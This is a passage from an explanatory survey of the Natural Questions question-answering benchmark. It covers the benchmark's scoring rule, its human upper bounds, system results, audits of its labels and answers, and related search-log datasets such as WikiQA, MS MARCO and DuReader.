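This breakdown allows at most nine different wordings. The count of 11 may include the same words more than once, marked in different places on the page.

### The scoring rule

Collecting 25 annotations for every test question would have cost too much, so the development and test sets have five. The rule for scoring a system's answer has two parts:

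1. If at least two of the five annotators marked an answer, the system must give an answer, and it must be identical to one that at least one of them marked.
2. If fewer than two marked an answer, the system must return null.

The same rule applies separately to long and short answers. Suppose one annotator marks "lungs", another marks "the lungs", and the other three mark null. A system gets credit for either phrase, but not for "to the lungs" or null. If the second annotator had also marked null, null would be the only correct response.

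The minimum of two annotators out of five, or 40%, came partly from the expert study. Where at least 40% of the 25 annotators had found a long answer, the experts accepted 114 of the 122 sampled answers (93%). Where fewer than 40% had, the experts rejected 35%. (The paper gives this fraction as 11 out of 17, but 11 must be the number they accepted, because 6 out of 17 is 35%.) So most of the answers that annotators marked below the cut-off were acceptable, but a system that gives one of them will usually lose credit.

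From this rule, Kwiatkowski and colleagues define precision and recall:

precision = correct answers given / all answers given

recall = correct answers given / questions where at least two annotators marked an answer

A null doesn't count as an answer in either formula. NQ F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and at least two annotators marked an answer for 50 of them. A system answers 40 questions and gets 30 right. Its precision is 30/40, its recall is 30/50, and its NQ F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / 1.35, or 66.7 on the usual scale of 0 to 100.

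Correctly declining to answer earns no direct credit on Natural Questions, but it avoids a wrong answer that would lower precision. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger note that on SQuAD 2.0, declining correctly counts as much as a fully correct answer, which makes it hard to tell from the score whether a system is good at answering or at declining. A program that always declines scores almost 50 on SQuAD 2.0 and 0 on Natural Questions.

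NQ F1 is stricter than SQuAD's scores in other ways. SQuAD's clean-up would treat "lungs" and "the lungs" as the same answer, and token F1 would give partial credit for "to the lungs". NQ F1 also takes into account where the answer appears on the page. *Meta Answering for Machine Reading* (Börschinger, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that correctly answers "Kevin Kline" but is scored as wrong under the official rule because it marks the name in a different place from the annotators.

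The question about blood illustrates how this strictness can reject a correct answer. If five annotators are drawn at random from the 25, the chance that at least one of them marked "to the lungs" is about 78%, and the chance that at least one marked "lungs" is about 62%. A system that correctly answers "lungs" would therefore be marked wrong in about 38% of draws.

The rule can also count a poor answer as correct. Only 9 of the 25 annotators found a long answer to the question about Dorothy, and six of those nine chose a passage that the experts rejected. If five of the 25 annotators were drawn at random, a system that returned that passage would be marked correct about 58% of the time, compared with 39% for a system that returned null.

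### Why a system can beat one annotator

When people disagree, the best way to score well isn't to act like any one of them. Suppose that for some question each annotator, independently, has a 40% chance of marking a certain paragraph and otherwise marks null. The chance that at least two of five mark it is one minus the chances that none or exactly one does:

1 − 0.6⁵ − 5 × 0.4 × 0.6⁴ = 0.663

A system is therefore right with probability 0.663 if it always returns the paragraph and 0.337 if it always returns null. A system that copies a randomly chosen annotator returns the paragraph 40% of the time and null 60% of the time, so its chance of being right is 0.4 × 0.663 + 0.6 × 0.337, or 0.467.

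The system that always answers beats the annotator by 20 points without reading the page any better, because it only has to predict that enough annotators will find the paragraph acceptable. Kwiatkowski and colleagues calculate that in this simple case, with one possible answer, answering improves a system's score whenever more than about 31% of annotators would answer.

The gap in NQ F1 is even larger. If every test question were like this one, always answering would give a precision of 66.3% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of about 80. A single annotator would have the same precision but a recall of 40%, for an F1 of about 50.

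Each training question has only one annotation, so the training data doesn't show how much annotators disagree on any particular question. But a system trained on more than 300,000 questions can learn from similar ones roughly how often people accept a given kind of passage. Kwiatkowski and colleagues call it a critical point that such a system can outscore a single annotator.

### The super-annotator

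One person's score is easy to beat in principle, so the team wanted a higher target. For each question, it used five of the 25 annotations as references and combined the other 20 into a "super-annotator". This returned null if fewer than eight of the 20 contained an answer, and otherwise returned the most popular answer.

| Measure | Single annotator | Super-annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Long-answer precision | 80.4 | 90.0 |
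| Long-answer recall | 67.6 | 84.6 |
| Long-answer F1 | 73.4 | 87.2 |
| Short-answer precision | 63.4 | 79.1 |
| Short-answer recall | 52.6 | 72.6 |
| Short-answer F1 | 57.5 | 75.7 |

Combining annotations from 20 people raises the score by about 14 points for long answers and 18 for short ones. Recall rises most, as the worked example would suggest, because individuals often mark null where enough others find an answer for the question to count as answerable.

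The single annotator's precision also shows how harsh the rule is. The experts accepted 90% of the long answers that annotators marked, but only 80.4% counted as correct under the rule. For short answers, the figures were 84% and 63.4%. Allowing for sampling error, at least about a tenth of annotators' long answers and a fifth of their short ones were acceptable to the experts but counted as wrong. A short-answer F1 of 57.5 therefore doesn't mean that people get four in ten questions wrong.

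### The first systems

Kwiatkowski and colleagues published scores for several baselines, which are simple or existing methods for later systems to beat. Three of them needed no training and only attempted long answers. One always chose the first paragraph of the page. The other two used the 79% overlap in pages between the development and training sets. For each page, one copied the passage that annotators had marked most often in training. The other copied the passage marked for the training question with the most similar wording.

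One trained baseline was Document-QA, which had done well on SQuAD and TriviaQA. The other was a two-part system built for the new dataset, in which a model called DecAtt picked a paragraph and DocReader then marked a short answer inside it. The table gives NQ F1 on the test set.

| Baseline | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequently marked passage | 25.2 | – |
| First paragraph | 28.3 | – |
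| Passage for the closest training question | 31.4 | – |
| Document-QA | 45.7 | 35.1 |
| DecAtt + DocReader | 55.0 | 31.5 |

Copying from the closest training question got 57% of the two-part system's long-answer score without using the text of the page. We should be cautious about low scores on this dataset, because a system can reach about 30 this way. Search queries evidently allow shortcuts too, though these come from popular topics and the layout of Wikipedia pages rather than from wording borrowed from the passage.

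Some of the difficulty was in deciding whether to answer. On questions that had both a long and a short answer, the two-part system's long-answer F1 rose from about 55 to 68.0 and its short-answer F1 from about 31 to 40.4. The system also scored lower on lists and list items (32.0) than on paragraphs and tables (about 65), probably because lists were only 6% of the long answers it was trained on.

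### How quickly the gap closed

Alberti and colleagues, also at Google, surpassed these baselines in the month the dataset was released. They reported that a system using BERT, which had appeared a few months earlier, scored 66.2 on long answers and 52.1 on short ones.

Their system read the page in overlapping windows, scored each possible span, and subtracted a score for "no answer here". It returned the span with the highest result as the short answer and the paragraph, table or list around it as the long answer. If that result fell below a cut-off, it returned null. It never answered "yes" or "no" and never gave more than one short answer, so it could not answer some questions correctly.

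Alberti and colleagues say that BERT closed 30% of the gap between the original baselines and the super-annotator on long answers, and 50% on short answers. The 50% is measured from the two-part system's score. BERT closed about 43% of the gap when measured from the score of Document-QA, which was better at short answers.

The first strong result on Natural Questions, a dataset designed to replace SQuAD's kind of question, came from a model they had trained on SQuAD before training it on Natural Questions. They don't report a version without the SQuAD training, so we can't tell how much it helped.

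Ten months later, RikiNet passed the single annotator. Liu, Gong and colleagues, who describe the system in *RikiNet* (2020), believe it was the first single model to do so on both tasks. Their ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models, scored higher still. ReflectionNet, introduced in *No Answer is Better Than Wrong Answer* (Wang, Shou and colleagues, 2020), then took the lead on both tasks. It adds a second stage of training to recognise when the first answer is wrong or when there is no answer. The last system in the table, from *Poolingformer* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2021), could read 4,096 tokens at a time instead of BERT's 512.

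| System | Date | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DecAtt + DocReader | January 2019 | 55.0 | 31.5 |
| BERT | January 2019 | 66.2 | 52.1 |
| RikiNet, single model | November 2019 | 74.3 | 57.9 |
| RikiNet, ensemble | November 2019 | 76.1 | 61.3 |
| ReflectionNet, ensemble | May 2020 | 77.2 | 64.1 |
| Poolingformer, ensemble | 2021 | 79.8 | 61.6 |
| Single annotator | – | 73.4 | 57.5 |
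| Super-annotator | – | 87.2 | 75.7 |

Part of the later progress came from better decisions about when to answer. In Zhang and colleagues' development-set results, the single-model version of ReflectionNet had a short-answer precision of 69.3%, compared with 61.4% for RikiNet. ReflectionNet's recall was about two points lower, but its F1 was two points higher.

By 2021, the best long-answer score on Natural Questions was still 7 points below the super-annotator, and the best short-answer score was nearly 12 points below. But SQuAD's official human score compares one worker with a few others, so the equivalent on Natural Questions is the single annotator. Systems passed that mark in about two years on SQuAD and in ten months on Natural Questions, where they had the advantage that BERT already existed when Google released the benchmark. Much of the apparent difference in how long systems took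 to reach the human score on the two benchmarks comes from how their designers defined that score.

### Is the upper bound sound?

The basic method is good because the super-annotator is scored against five references that were not chosen to agree with it. Kwiatkowski and colleagues contrast this with HotpotQA, whose designers collected four annotations per question and treated the one that agreed best with the other three as the human's attempt. That makes people look more consistent than they are and may set a target that nothing can reach.

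The super-annotator's score of 87.2 isn't strictly an upper bound. The super-annotator returns an answer only if at least eight of its 20 annotators (40%) marked it, but the team calculated that, when there is only one possible answer, returning it is more likely to be right than wrong once about 31% of annotators would mark it. If seven of the 20 mark the same paragraph and the others mark null, the super-annotator returns null. But if 35% of all annotators would mark that paragraph, returning it would be right about 57% of the time. A system that judged such cases better could, in principle, score above 87.2.

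The estimate also comes from few questions. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) recommends giving confidence intervals with measures of annotator agreement, but the Natural Questions table of human scores has none. The Natural Questions abstract mentions 302 questions with 25 annotations each, while the paper's account of the study describes only the 139 for which the first annotator had found an answer. The larger set probably includes questions whose first annotation was null, since 139 is 46% of 302, close to the 49% of training questions with a long answer.

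If the team used all 302 questions and about half counted as answerable, sampling error alone could move the super-annotator's long-answer recall by about six points in either direction. If it used only the 139, the bound is probably too high, because at least one annotator had already found an answer to every question, which left fewer chances to give an answer when null was correct.

Börschinger and colleagues' results show how much scores can vary between samples of this size. They compared BERT with the original annotators on short answers. For each question, they treated one annotation as the human's attempt and resampled the other four to make five references. Their study had three conditions, and in each condition five people answered 100 random questions apiece. BERT scored 50.5 to the annotators' 51.5 on the first set of questions, 52.9 to 57.2 on the second, and 61.4 to 50.9 on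 the third.

A bigger problem is how people interpret the bound. The 87% is the score of a committee of 20 annotators, not any one person, and it measures how well the committee predicts which answers five more annotators will mark. On its page for the dataset, Google calls 87% and 76% a "human upper bound" and discusses "matching human performance".

Clark and colleagues distinguish two things that a human score could measure. In a "fair contest", such as a quiz, the score would be the chance that the judges accept a correct answer, and the judges would need a full list of correct answers. In a game of "preferred answers", players try to give the answer that most users would choose. The super-annotator does well at this second game. Choosing preferred answers is a sensible goal for a search engine, provided that annotators prefer what users prefer, but it isn't the same as reading ability.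 Somebody who understands the page perfectly and marks "the lungs" can still score lower than a group of annotators whose pooled answer is the more popular "to the lungs".

The single annotator's score isn't a good measure of people's ability either. In another part of Börschinger and colleagues' study, five people chose among BERT's suggested answers after seeing only a few words of text around each one, and could ask two question-answering systems further questions. The best of the five scored 63.3, while the annotators, who had the whole page, scored 50.9 on the same questions. The best score overstates how well the five did as a group, but their average was also higher than the annotators' score, at 55.5. Some of their answers that were marked wrong may also have been right. One person gave "3 September" as the date the United Kingdom entered the Second World War, and this was counted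 as a mistake because the question was supposed to have no answer.

The dataset may still show which of two systems is better, despite these disagreements. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (2021) describes a later competition that used questions from Natural Questions, in which three raters checked the systems' answers by hand. Only 51.5% of the questions counted as unambiguous, meaning that no rater called them ambiguous and at least three of the five original annotators had given a valid short answer. Most systems did better on these questions, but the organisers concluded that they could rank the systems consistently despite the ambiguity.

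Small leads are less reliable than large ones. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger used simulations to estimate how many questions a test needs to separate two systems with 95% confidence. In their example, 2,500 are enough if every question helps tell the systems apart, but 15,000 are needed if three-quarters are too easy, too hard or wrongly annotated. Natural Questions has 7,842 test questions. BERT's 11-point jump on long answers is clearly real, but the one- or two-point gaps between later leaders might not be.

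## What audits of Natural Questions found

Natural Questions, unlike the original SQuAD, requires a system to find the relevant passage on a long page and recognise when the page has no answer. In *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, Asai and Choi (2020) tested how much of the dataset's difficulty comes from these two tasks. They gave hints to ETC, a system for reading long documents that scored within 3 points of the leaders. One hint was the paragraph containing the answer, and the other was whether the question had a short answer, only a long answer, or neither.

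| Reader | Long-answer F1 | Short-answer F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ETC, no hints | 75.8 | 57.4 |
| ETC, given the answer type | 84.6 | 62.5 |
| ETC, given the paragraph | – | 62.4 |
| ETC, given both | – | 68.3 |
| Single annotator | 73.4 | 57.5 |
| Super-annotator | 87.2 | 75.7 |

Each hint alone added about 5 points to the short-answer score, and the two together added 11. On long answers, the answer type alone brought ETC within 3 points of the super-annotator, which pools 20 people's annotations. So ETC could usually pick the best paragraph but was often wrong about whether it was good enough to return.

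With both hints, ETC scored well above a single annotator on short answers. That comparison favors ETC, because the annotators had no hints and lost many points by marking null where others found an answer. DocReader is a fairer comparison. It scored 57.7 under almost the same conditions in Google's original tests, so systems had gained about 11 points on the part of the task that most resembles SQuAD. Nearly a third of ETC's short answers still didn't match an annotated one, but it's unclear how many were real mistakes, because harmless differences such as "lungs" for "the lungs" count as errors under NQ F1.

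### Spotting questions that have no answer

Kwiatkowski and colleagues had argued that systems can spot SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions with little reasoning, unlike those in Natural Questions. A second experiment by Asai and Choi helps test this claim. They trained BERT to predict from the question alone whether it had an answer, then checked how often leading systems, which also saw the text, predicted this correctly.

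| Accuracy (%) | Natural Questions | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the commoner label | 58.9 | 50.0 |
| Question only | 72.7 | 63.0 |
| Question and text | 82.5 | 94.1 |
| Agreement between two annotators | 78.9 | – |
| Agreement of one annotator with the majority | 85.6 | – |

Showing a model only the question raised its accuracy at predicting answerability by about 14 points on Natural Questions and 13 on SQuAD 2.0. The wording of real queries was therefore at least as strong a clue to answerability as the wording of questions that workers had deliberately made unanswerable.

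Asai and Choi looked at 50 of the real queries that both BERT and ETC had classified correctly. About a third were plainly too vague or weren't questions, such as "history of 1st world war in Bangla language". Some contained a telltale phrase, as in "Which of the following would result in an snp?", which presumably comes from a multiple-choice exam and can't be answered without the choices. Others asked for rankings, such as "top 10 air defense systems in the world", which a single paragraph seldom provides.

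Given the text, the best system was right 94.1% of the time on SQuAD 2.0, so the dataset's unanswerable questions had become easy to spot. Spotting them may still take careful reasoning, because a system that notices that the passage says "domestic" where the question says "foreign" could have compared the two closely.

The lower score on Natural Questions also doesn't prove that real queries need more reasoning. ETC agreed with the final label more often than two annotators agreed with each other, and only 3 points less often than a single annotator agreed with the majority. The single-annotator figure is slightly too high, because each annotator's own label counts towards the majority. People probably also disagreed about much of what ETC got wrong. ETC also had to search a whole page, while the SQuAD system had one paragraph.

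### Why annotators found no answer

Asai and Choi studied what the null label covers by examining 450 development questions that all five annotators had marked null. They searched the web for answers and sorted the questions by the reason for the label.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ill-defined question | 38% | the judds love can build a bridge album |
| Factual question, answered elsewhere | 25% | when is this is us season 2 released on dvd |
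| Needs a longer answer | 20% | what is the difference between a bernese mountain dog and a swiss mountain dog |
| Answer present but missed | 8% | who played will smith's girlfriend in independence day |
| Needs several passages | 6% | how many states in india have at least one international border |
| False premise | 3% | what harry potter movie came out in 2008 |

About half of these were clear questions that failed because of the task's rules. Either Google had supplied a page without the answer, or no single passage could hold the full answer.

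Google may have served some people who typed ill-defined queries well. Whoever typed the name of the Judds' album probably wanted information about it, and Google found the album's Wikipedia page. Under the null label, this counts as a failed request because the query isn't a specific question.

These queries were the easiest for systems to reject. Given no accompanying text, BERT wrongly classed only 8.5% of them as answerable, and ETC 7.2%. They are also the largest group, so the dataset's test of whether systems correctly decline to answer partly measures their ability to recognise badly worded queries.

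ETC did worse on factual questions paired with the wrong page, treating 24% of them as answerable. Asked "who sang the song angel of my life", it confidently answered Billy Joel because the page was about his song "My Life". Jia and Liang provoked the same mistake by adding sentences meant to mislead the system, but here it came from ordinary Google search results.

For the question about *Independence Day*, the page named the actress, Vivica A. Fox, but all five annotators missed her. ETC predicted an answer for about half of these missed-answer questions, and in some cases its answer was correct but was marked wrong. The 8% figure covers only questions that five people had checked. Each training question had just one annotator, so missed answers are probably more common among the null labels in the training data.

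### Questions that assume too much

People who don't know a subject sometimes ask about things that don't exist. In *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021) checked how often this explains a null. They took 100 questions that contained words such as "who" or "where" and that all five annotators had marked null. In 30 of them, the page didn't support an assumption in the question. For example, "what is the stock symbol for mars candy" assumes that Mars is publicly traded, which it isn't. About 69% of the development questions contain such question words, so Kim and colleagues estimated that unsupported assumptions explain about 21% of all nulls.

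That is seven times Asai and Choi's 3%, but Asai and Choi counted assumptions that were false, while Kim and colleagues counted any that the page didn't confirm. In 19 of Kim and colleagues' 30 cases, the assumption came from the question word, because asking who did something implies that somebody did. A person who asks "where can i buy a japanese dwarf flying squirrel" assumes that someone sells them. A page about the animal's anatomy can't confirm this, but it may still be true. The 3% is therefore the better estimate of how often people's questions contained a false assumption.

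The two groups agree on another point. Kim and colleagues also found that 8% of their null questions were answerable from the page.

They then asked five people to compare replies to 100 questions with doubtful assumptions. The raters preferred a reply that identified the assumption to one that only called the question unanswerable. The preferred reply would earn no credit on Natural Questions, where null is the only correct response to such a question.

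### What the filters left out

The dataset includes the null questions but leaves out many others. Google's team excluded queries of fewer than eight words, used patterns that missed most "how to" questions, and kept only queries with a Wikipedia page among Google's top five results.

Each of these choices probably changed the mix of questions. "How to" questions usually call for a series of steps, so leaving them out favors questions that a brief fact can answer. Short queries give a system fewer clues to what the person wants, so leaving them out may make queries seem easier to interpret than they are.

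Natural Questions kept only questions for which Google ranked a Wikipedia page highly, but some of the answers were on other sites. Asai and Choi traced the answers to 119 of the factual questions that annotators had marked null. They found 90 on other websites, 26 on a different Wikipedia page, and three in a table or summary box on the original page. The discarded questions, for which Google had not ranked a Wikipedia page highly, probably needed other sites even more often. People also use search engines to compare prices or find local businesses, and an encyclopedia is little help with either.

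The dataset also depends on how good Google's search was at the time. For "when did the salvation army come to australia", Google returned a page about the Safe Schools Coalition Australia. A question like this was kept as a null example, but if Google found no Wikipedia page, the question was left out. The dataset is therefore missing some of the searches where people most needed a better system.

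According to Rogers and colleagues, people don't put complicated questions to a search engine. If so, no filter could recover those questions from search queries. Asai and Choi's results weakly support their claim. Only 6% of the null queries from Google needed several passages, but in TyDi QA, whose workers weren't writing for a search engine, the figure was 32% in Russian and 20% in Korean. But it was only 4% in Bengali and 0% in Telugu, and each of these samples had only 50 to 100 questions. The differences might reflect what each language's Wikipedia covers, or just chance.

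Rogers and colleagues also point out that pairing an information-seeking question with a document likely to answer it makes the dataset much more like a probing one. The system gets one page instead of the whole web that the person could search. A widely used version of Natural Questions removes that page, along with much else.

### The reduced version, NQ-open

Lee and colleagues created this version, NQ-open, for their 2019 search experiments. They kept only questions with a short answer, discarded answers of more than five tokens, and removed the accompanying Wikipedia pages. A system must then search for evidence or, if it is a language model, answer from memory. Answers are scored by exact match.

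NQ-open has 79,168 training questions and 8,757 development questions, which together make up only 29% of the original training set. It leaves out all null questions and those with only a long answer, such as the one about the queen's signature. It also leaves out questions whose short answer is over five tokens, about a fifth of those that had a short answer. Lee and colleagues excluded these because answers with many tokens often look like extracts from a page rather than standard answers.

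NQ-open therefore removes one of the two difficulties that Asai and Choi identified. Every question has an answer, so a system loses nothing by always guessing. The other difficulty, finding the evidence, becomes much greater. NQ-open is a good test of search, but it can't measure whether a system would mislead someone whose question has no answer.

The test set also has a larger share of questions on which people disagree than the training set does, as Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) explain in *AmbigQA*. Its 3,610 questions come from the original development set, where each question had five annotators, and a question qualified if any one of them gave a short answer. Suppose that half of all annotators would give a short answer to some question. With one annotator, as in the training set, the question has a 50% chance of getting into NQ-open. With five, the chance is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%.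 For 33.9% of the test questions, most annotators had found no short answer.

When only one of five annotators gave a short answer, the original scoring rule requires a system to return null (no answer), while NQ-open requires it to return that one annotator's answer.

The usual scores hide this difference because test questions have more reference answers, 1.8 on average compared with 1.2 in the development set, which gives systems more chances to match one. DPR, the learned retriever from Karpukhin and colleagues, combined with a reader, scored 39.8 on the development set and 41.5 on the test set. When Min and colleagues counted only the first reference answer, its scores fell to 37.0 on the development set and 29.8 on the test set.

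### Questions with several answers

Min and colleagues mainly wanted to measure ambiguity. They paid workers to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each of 14,042 NQ-open questions and to reword the question to fit each answer. Workers found more than one answer for 51% of the development questions and 56% of the test questions.

One person asked when the first Harry Potter film came out, which could mean its London premiere on 4 November 2001 or its cinema release on 16 November. Another asked how many sacks (tackles of the opposing quarterback) Clay Matthews had in his career, but two American football players have that name, with totals of 69.5 and 91.5. In a sample of 100 questions, the most common problem was that it was unclear which event the person meant, which affected 39%. In 23%, it was unclear which person or thing they meant.

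Many of these ambiguities would matter little to a user. Most people asking about the film probably want the date it opened to the public. The instructions also increased the count by letting workers list up to three recent answers to questions that depend on when someone asks, such as "When does the new family guy season come out?", although the person presumably wanted only the next season.

Even workers who were looking for alternative answers often found different ones from each other. When Min and colleagues scored one worker's answers against another's, the F1 was only 60.8. A second group of workers then checked and combined the answers, and the researchers agreed much more closely with a sample of the results, with an F1 of 89.0.

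Real information-seeking should also produce ambiguous questions, since someone who has never heard of the other Clay Matthews can't specify which one they mean. Rogers and colleagues note that ambiguity makes the questions more natural but also problematic for a benchmark.

A system that gives the total for the other Matthews gets no credit unless an annotator happened to choose that total. Min and colleagues checked 50 of their own system's predictions, and it had correctly answered 13 of the 20 questions that had a single answer (65%). A version of this system scored about 42% on all of NQ-open. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that unmarked ambiguity lowers scores considerably.

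### Questions repeated from the training set

Another flaw, overlap between the training and test sets, raises scores. Google's team made sure that no two questions in Natural Questions were identical, but many mean the same thing. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) compared 1,000 NQ-open test questions with the training set and found that 32.5% had a counterpart with the same meaning and the same answer. For example, the test set has "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and the training set has "who does max voice in a goofy movie". The paper also found that 63.6% of test questions had an answer that appeared in the training set, often even when the question was new.

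Lewis and colleagues then split the exact-match scores of several systems by type of overlap. DPR and FiD search Wikipedia. T5-11B and BART are language models that were trained on the dataset's training questions and answer without searching any text. The last system finds the most similar training question and copies its answer.

| System | All questions | Repeated question | Only the answer repeated | Neither repeated |
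|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| DPR | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copying the closest question's answer | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

BART did no better overall than copying, and almost all its correct answers appeared in its training data. FiD could clearly do more, but its overall score of 51.4 is still a poor guide to how well it handles new questions with new answers.

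Memorisation doesn't explain all of the difference between the columns. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that answers that never appear among the 79,168 training questions tend to be obscure, so even a system that had memorised nothing would probably score lower in the last column.

A follow-up by Liu, Lewis and colleagues (2021), *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*, sorted the questions by what was new about them. On questions naming a person or thing absent from the training questions, FiD scored 47.7, only 5 points below its overall score in that study, while T5-11B scored 12.6, down from 36.6 overall. The difference is apparently that FiD can look up an unfamiliar name, whereas T5-11B relies on memory. FiD did worse on questions that combined familiar elements in a new way, scoring 40.0.

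Lewis and colleagues found just as much repetition in TriviaQA, at 33.6%, so it isn't peculiar to search queries. Repetition may be realistic in search logs, since many people want to know the same things and a search engine can serve them a stored answer. But whatever its cause, a third of the Natural Questions test set mainly measures whether a system can reproduce an answer from its training data.

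### Correct answers that the scoring rejects

A language model writes its own answer instead of marking a span, so even a correct answer often fails exact match. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) manually judged 12 systems' answers to 301 NQ-open test questions. Two researchers checked each answer, using a search engine where necessary, and a third settled disagreements. InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, had no access to documents, while the other systems in the table searched Wikipedia.

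| System | Exact match | Judged correct by people |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9 | 75.8 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 58.8 |
| FiD-KD | 50.8 | 73.1 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 73.1 |

InstructGPT was far behind by exact match but came first by human judgement when shown 64 example questions and answers, although it led FiD-KD and EMDR² by only about eight questions. The examples raised its exact-match score by 21 points but its human-judged accuracy by only 4, so they mostly taught it to answer in the format the scoring program requires.

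Kamalloo and colleagues collected 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected. Half expressed the reference answer in different words. Another 21% answered questions that call for a list or have many possible answers, and 15% were more or less precise than the reference, such as "July 4, 1960" for "1960". The remaining 14% involved an ambiguous question or a wrong reference answer. For example, the reference answer for the largest ethnic group in Mexico is "K'iche", a Maya people, when it should be "Mestizos".

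GPT-4 did better than InstructGPT. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) reports that people judged 80.3% of GPT-4's answers to Natural Questions correct, while string matching accepted 61.8%. The ranking also changed with the scoring method, with Microsoft's BingChat ahead of GPT-4 by string matching (65.4%) but behind it by human judgment (78.2%). Both models are now several generations old, so these figures don't show what current models can do.

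The scoring problem persists in newer work. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) tested language models on 3,000 NQ-open questions and 5,000 from TriviaQA, and scored the answers with a program that accepted near matches as well as exact ones. A human check of 1,200 of the program's decisions put the share of correct answers marked wrong at 30.1%. At that rate, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 70%. Incomplete lists of reference answers accounted for 57% of the wrongly marked answers, and wordy answers for 32%.

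NQ-open is still used. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) uses exact match on Natural Questions to measure how factual a model is. *Model What Matters* (2026) uses the 3,610 test questions to evaluate agents that can search Wikipedia over several turns. Comparing two versions of one model this way may be reasonable if both phrase their answers alike, but it is riskier for models with different styles, as InstructGPT's results show.

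### Wrong, outdated and leaked answers

Some reference answers are wrong, and better matching can't fix that. For 29.4% of Min and colleagues' development questions, none of the answers their workers found matched the NQ-open reference. The researchers examined 50 of these cases and judged the reference wrong in 26%, which suggests that roughly 8% of all the references are wrong. Because the sample was only 50, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 4% to 11%. For the question of who was inducted first into the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the reference is John Fitch, the earliest-born inventor on the page, but he was inducted in 2006, 33 years after Thomas Edison.

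Other answers were once correct but are now outdated. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, picked out questions whose answers change over time and looked up the current answers online. By July 2025, 24.2% of the reference answers to such questions in Natural Questions no longer matched the current ones. The share of outdated answers in the whole dataset must be smaller, since most facts about history or science don't change from year to year.

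Even the 24.2% may be too high. People who checked a sample of the automatic lookups found that the evidence didn't support about 10% of the retrieved answers, and such errors can make a valid reference answer look outdated. GPT-4o-mini, released a year earlier, also gave the supposedly current answer in almost every case where that answer differed from the reference. It's hard to see how it could have known so many recent facts. Jiang and colleagues had used the same model to extract answers from the retrieved pages, so the two sets of answers may share mistakes.

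Researchers can avoid some of this by freezing the evidence as well. The agents in *Model What Matters* search a copy of Wikipedia from 2018, close to when Google's annotators worked. That keeps the text consistent with the reference answers, but a language model may still give a more current answer from memory and lose credit for it.

Models may also have seen the test questions during training. Google keeps the original test set private, but NQ-open takes its test questions from the development set, which has been public since 2019. Anyone who trains a language model on web text could include them by accident. Lewis and colleagues showed how much a model can gain from seeing a question in advance, but the models they tested had trained on the dataset directly, which probably has a stronger effect than seeing a question once among billions of pages. A correct answer doesn't show that a model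 has seen the question, because it could have learned the fact from Wikipedia.

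## Other ways to collect questions from people who do not know the answer

Google's team took its questions from a search log and had annotators mark the answers on a Wikipedia page. Other researchers also wanted questions from people who didn't know the answer, but made different choices about what those people saw, who answered the questions and what form the answers took.

### Other search logs

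Microsoft released WikiQA a year before SQuAD appeared. Yang, Yih and Meek (2015) built it from queries that people sent to Bing in 2010 and 2011. They kept queries that began with a word such as "what" or ended in a question mark, and removed those that were titles, such as "how I met your mother", which left about 2% of the log. From these, they sampled about 3,000 queries that at least five people had sent and that had led to a click on a Wikipedia page. The click connects the page to the asker more closely than Google's ranking does in Natural Questions, because someone who typed the query thought the page was worth opening.

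Crowdworkers marked which sentences in the page's opening summary answered the question. Scoring is simple because a program only has to check how highly a system ranks a marked sentence. But answers further down the page don't count, and 59% of the 3,047 questions have no marked answer.

Yang and colleagues compared WikiQA with an older set built from TREC questions. On the older set, counting shared words scored higher than a neural network, with mean reciprocal ranks of 0.67 and 0.62. On WikiQA, the network scored higher, by 0.63 to 0.49. The most likely reason for the reversal is that the older set included a sentence only if it shared a word with the question, whereas a fifth of WikiQA's answers share no content words with their questions. The network also had more training questions on WikiQA, 2,118 instead of 94. Who asked the questions probably explains little of the reversal, because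 many of the TREC questions also came from search logs.

MS MARCO, also from Microsoft, is far larger. Bajaj, Campos and colleagues (2016) used a classifier to pick out Bing queries in which users sought a specific answer, including ones not phrased as questions, such as "barack obama age". The first version had 100,000 questions and a later one had more than a million. Bing supplied about ten passages from web pages for each query. Paid editors read these and wrote an answer in their own words, or marked the question as unanswerable.

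Written answers can address questions that no span of a passage would answer. One person asked "will I qualify for osap if i'm new in Canada", meaning Ontario's student aid program. A passage lists citizens, permanent residents and protected persons as eligible, so the answer depends on the asker's status.

Questions without a brief factual answer are common. *DuReader* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2017) classified 1,000 questions from one day of searches on Baidu, the Chinese search engine. Only 23.4% asked for a fact such as a name or date, the kind of question SQuAD's format suits best. Another 33.8% asked for an opinion, such as whether learning to play go improves intelligence, and Google's annotators would have marked those as bad questions.

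The full DuReader dataset has 200,000 questions. Workers wrote the answers from whole documents. These came either from Baidu's top five search results or from Baidu Zhidao, a site where users answer each other's questions. The work took 51,408 hours, or about 15 minutes per question, compared with 80 seconds per annotation in Natural Questions.

### Why written answers are hard to score

MS MARCO and DuReader use ROUGE-L and BLEU, which compare the words of an answer with those of a reference answer. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both, even with other words in between. It then combines precision and recall much as token F1 does. BLEU counts shared runs of up to four words.

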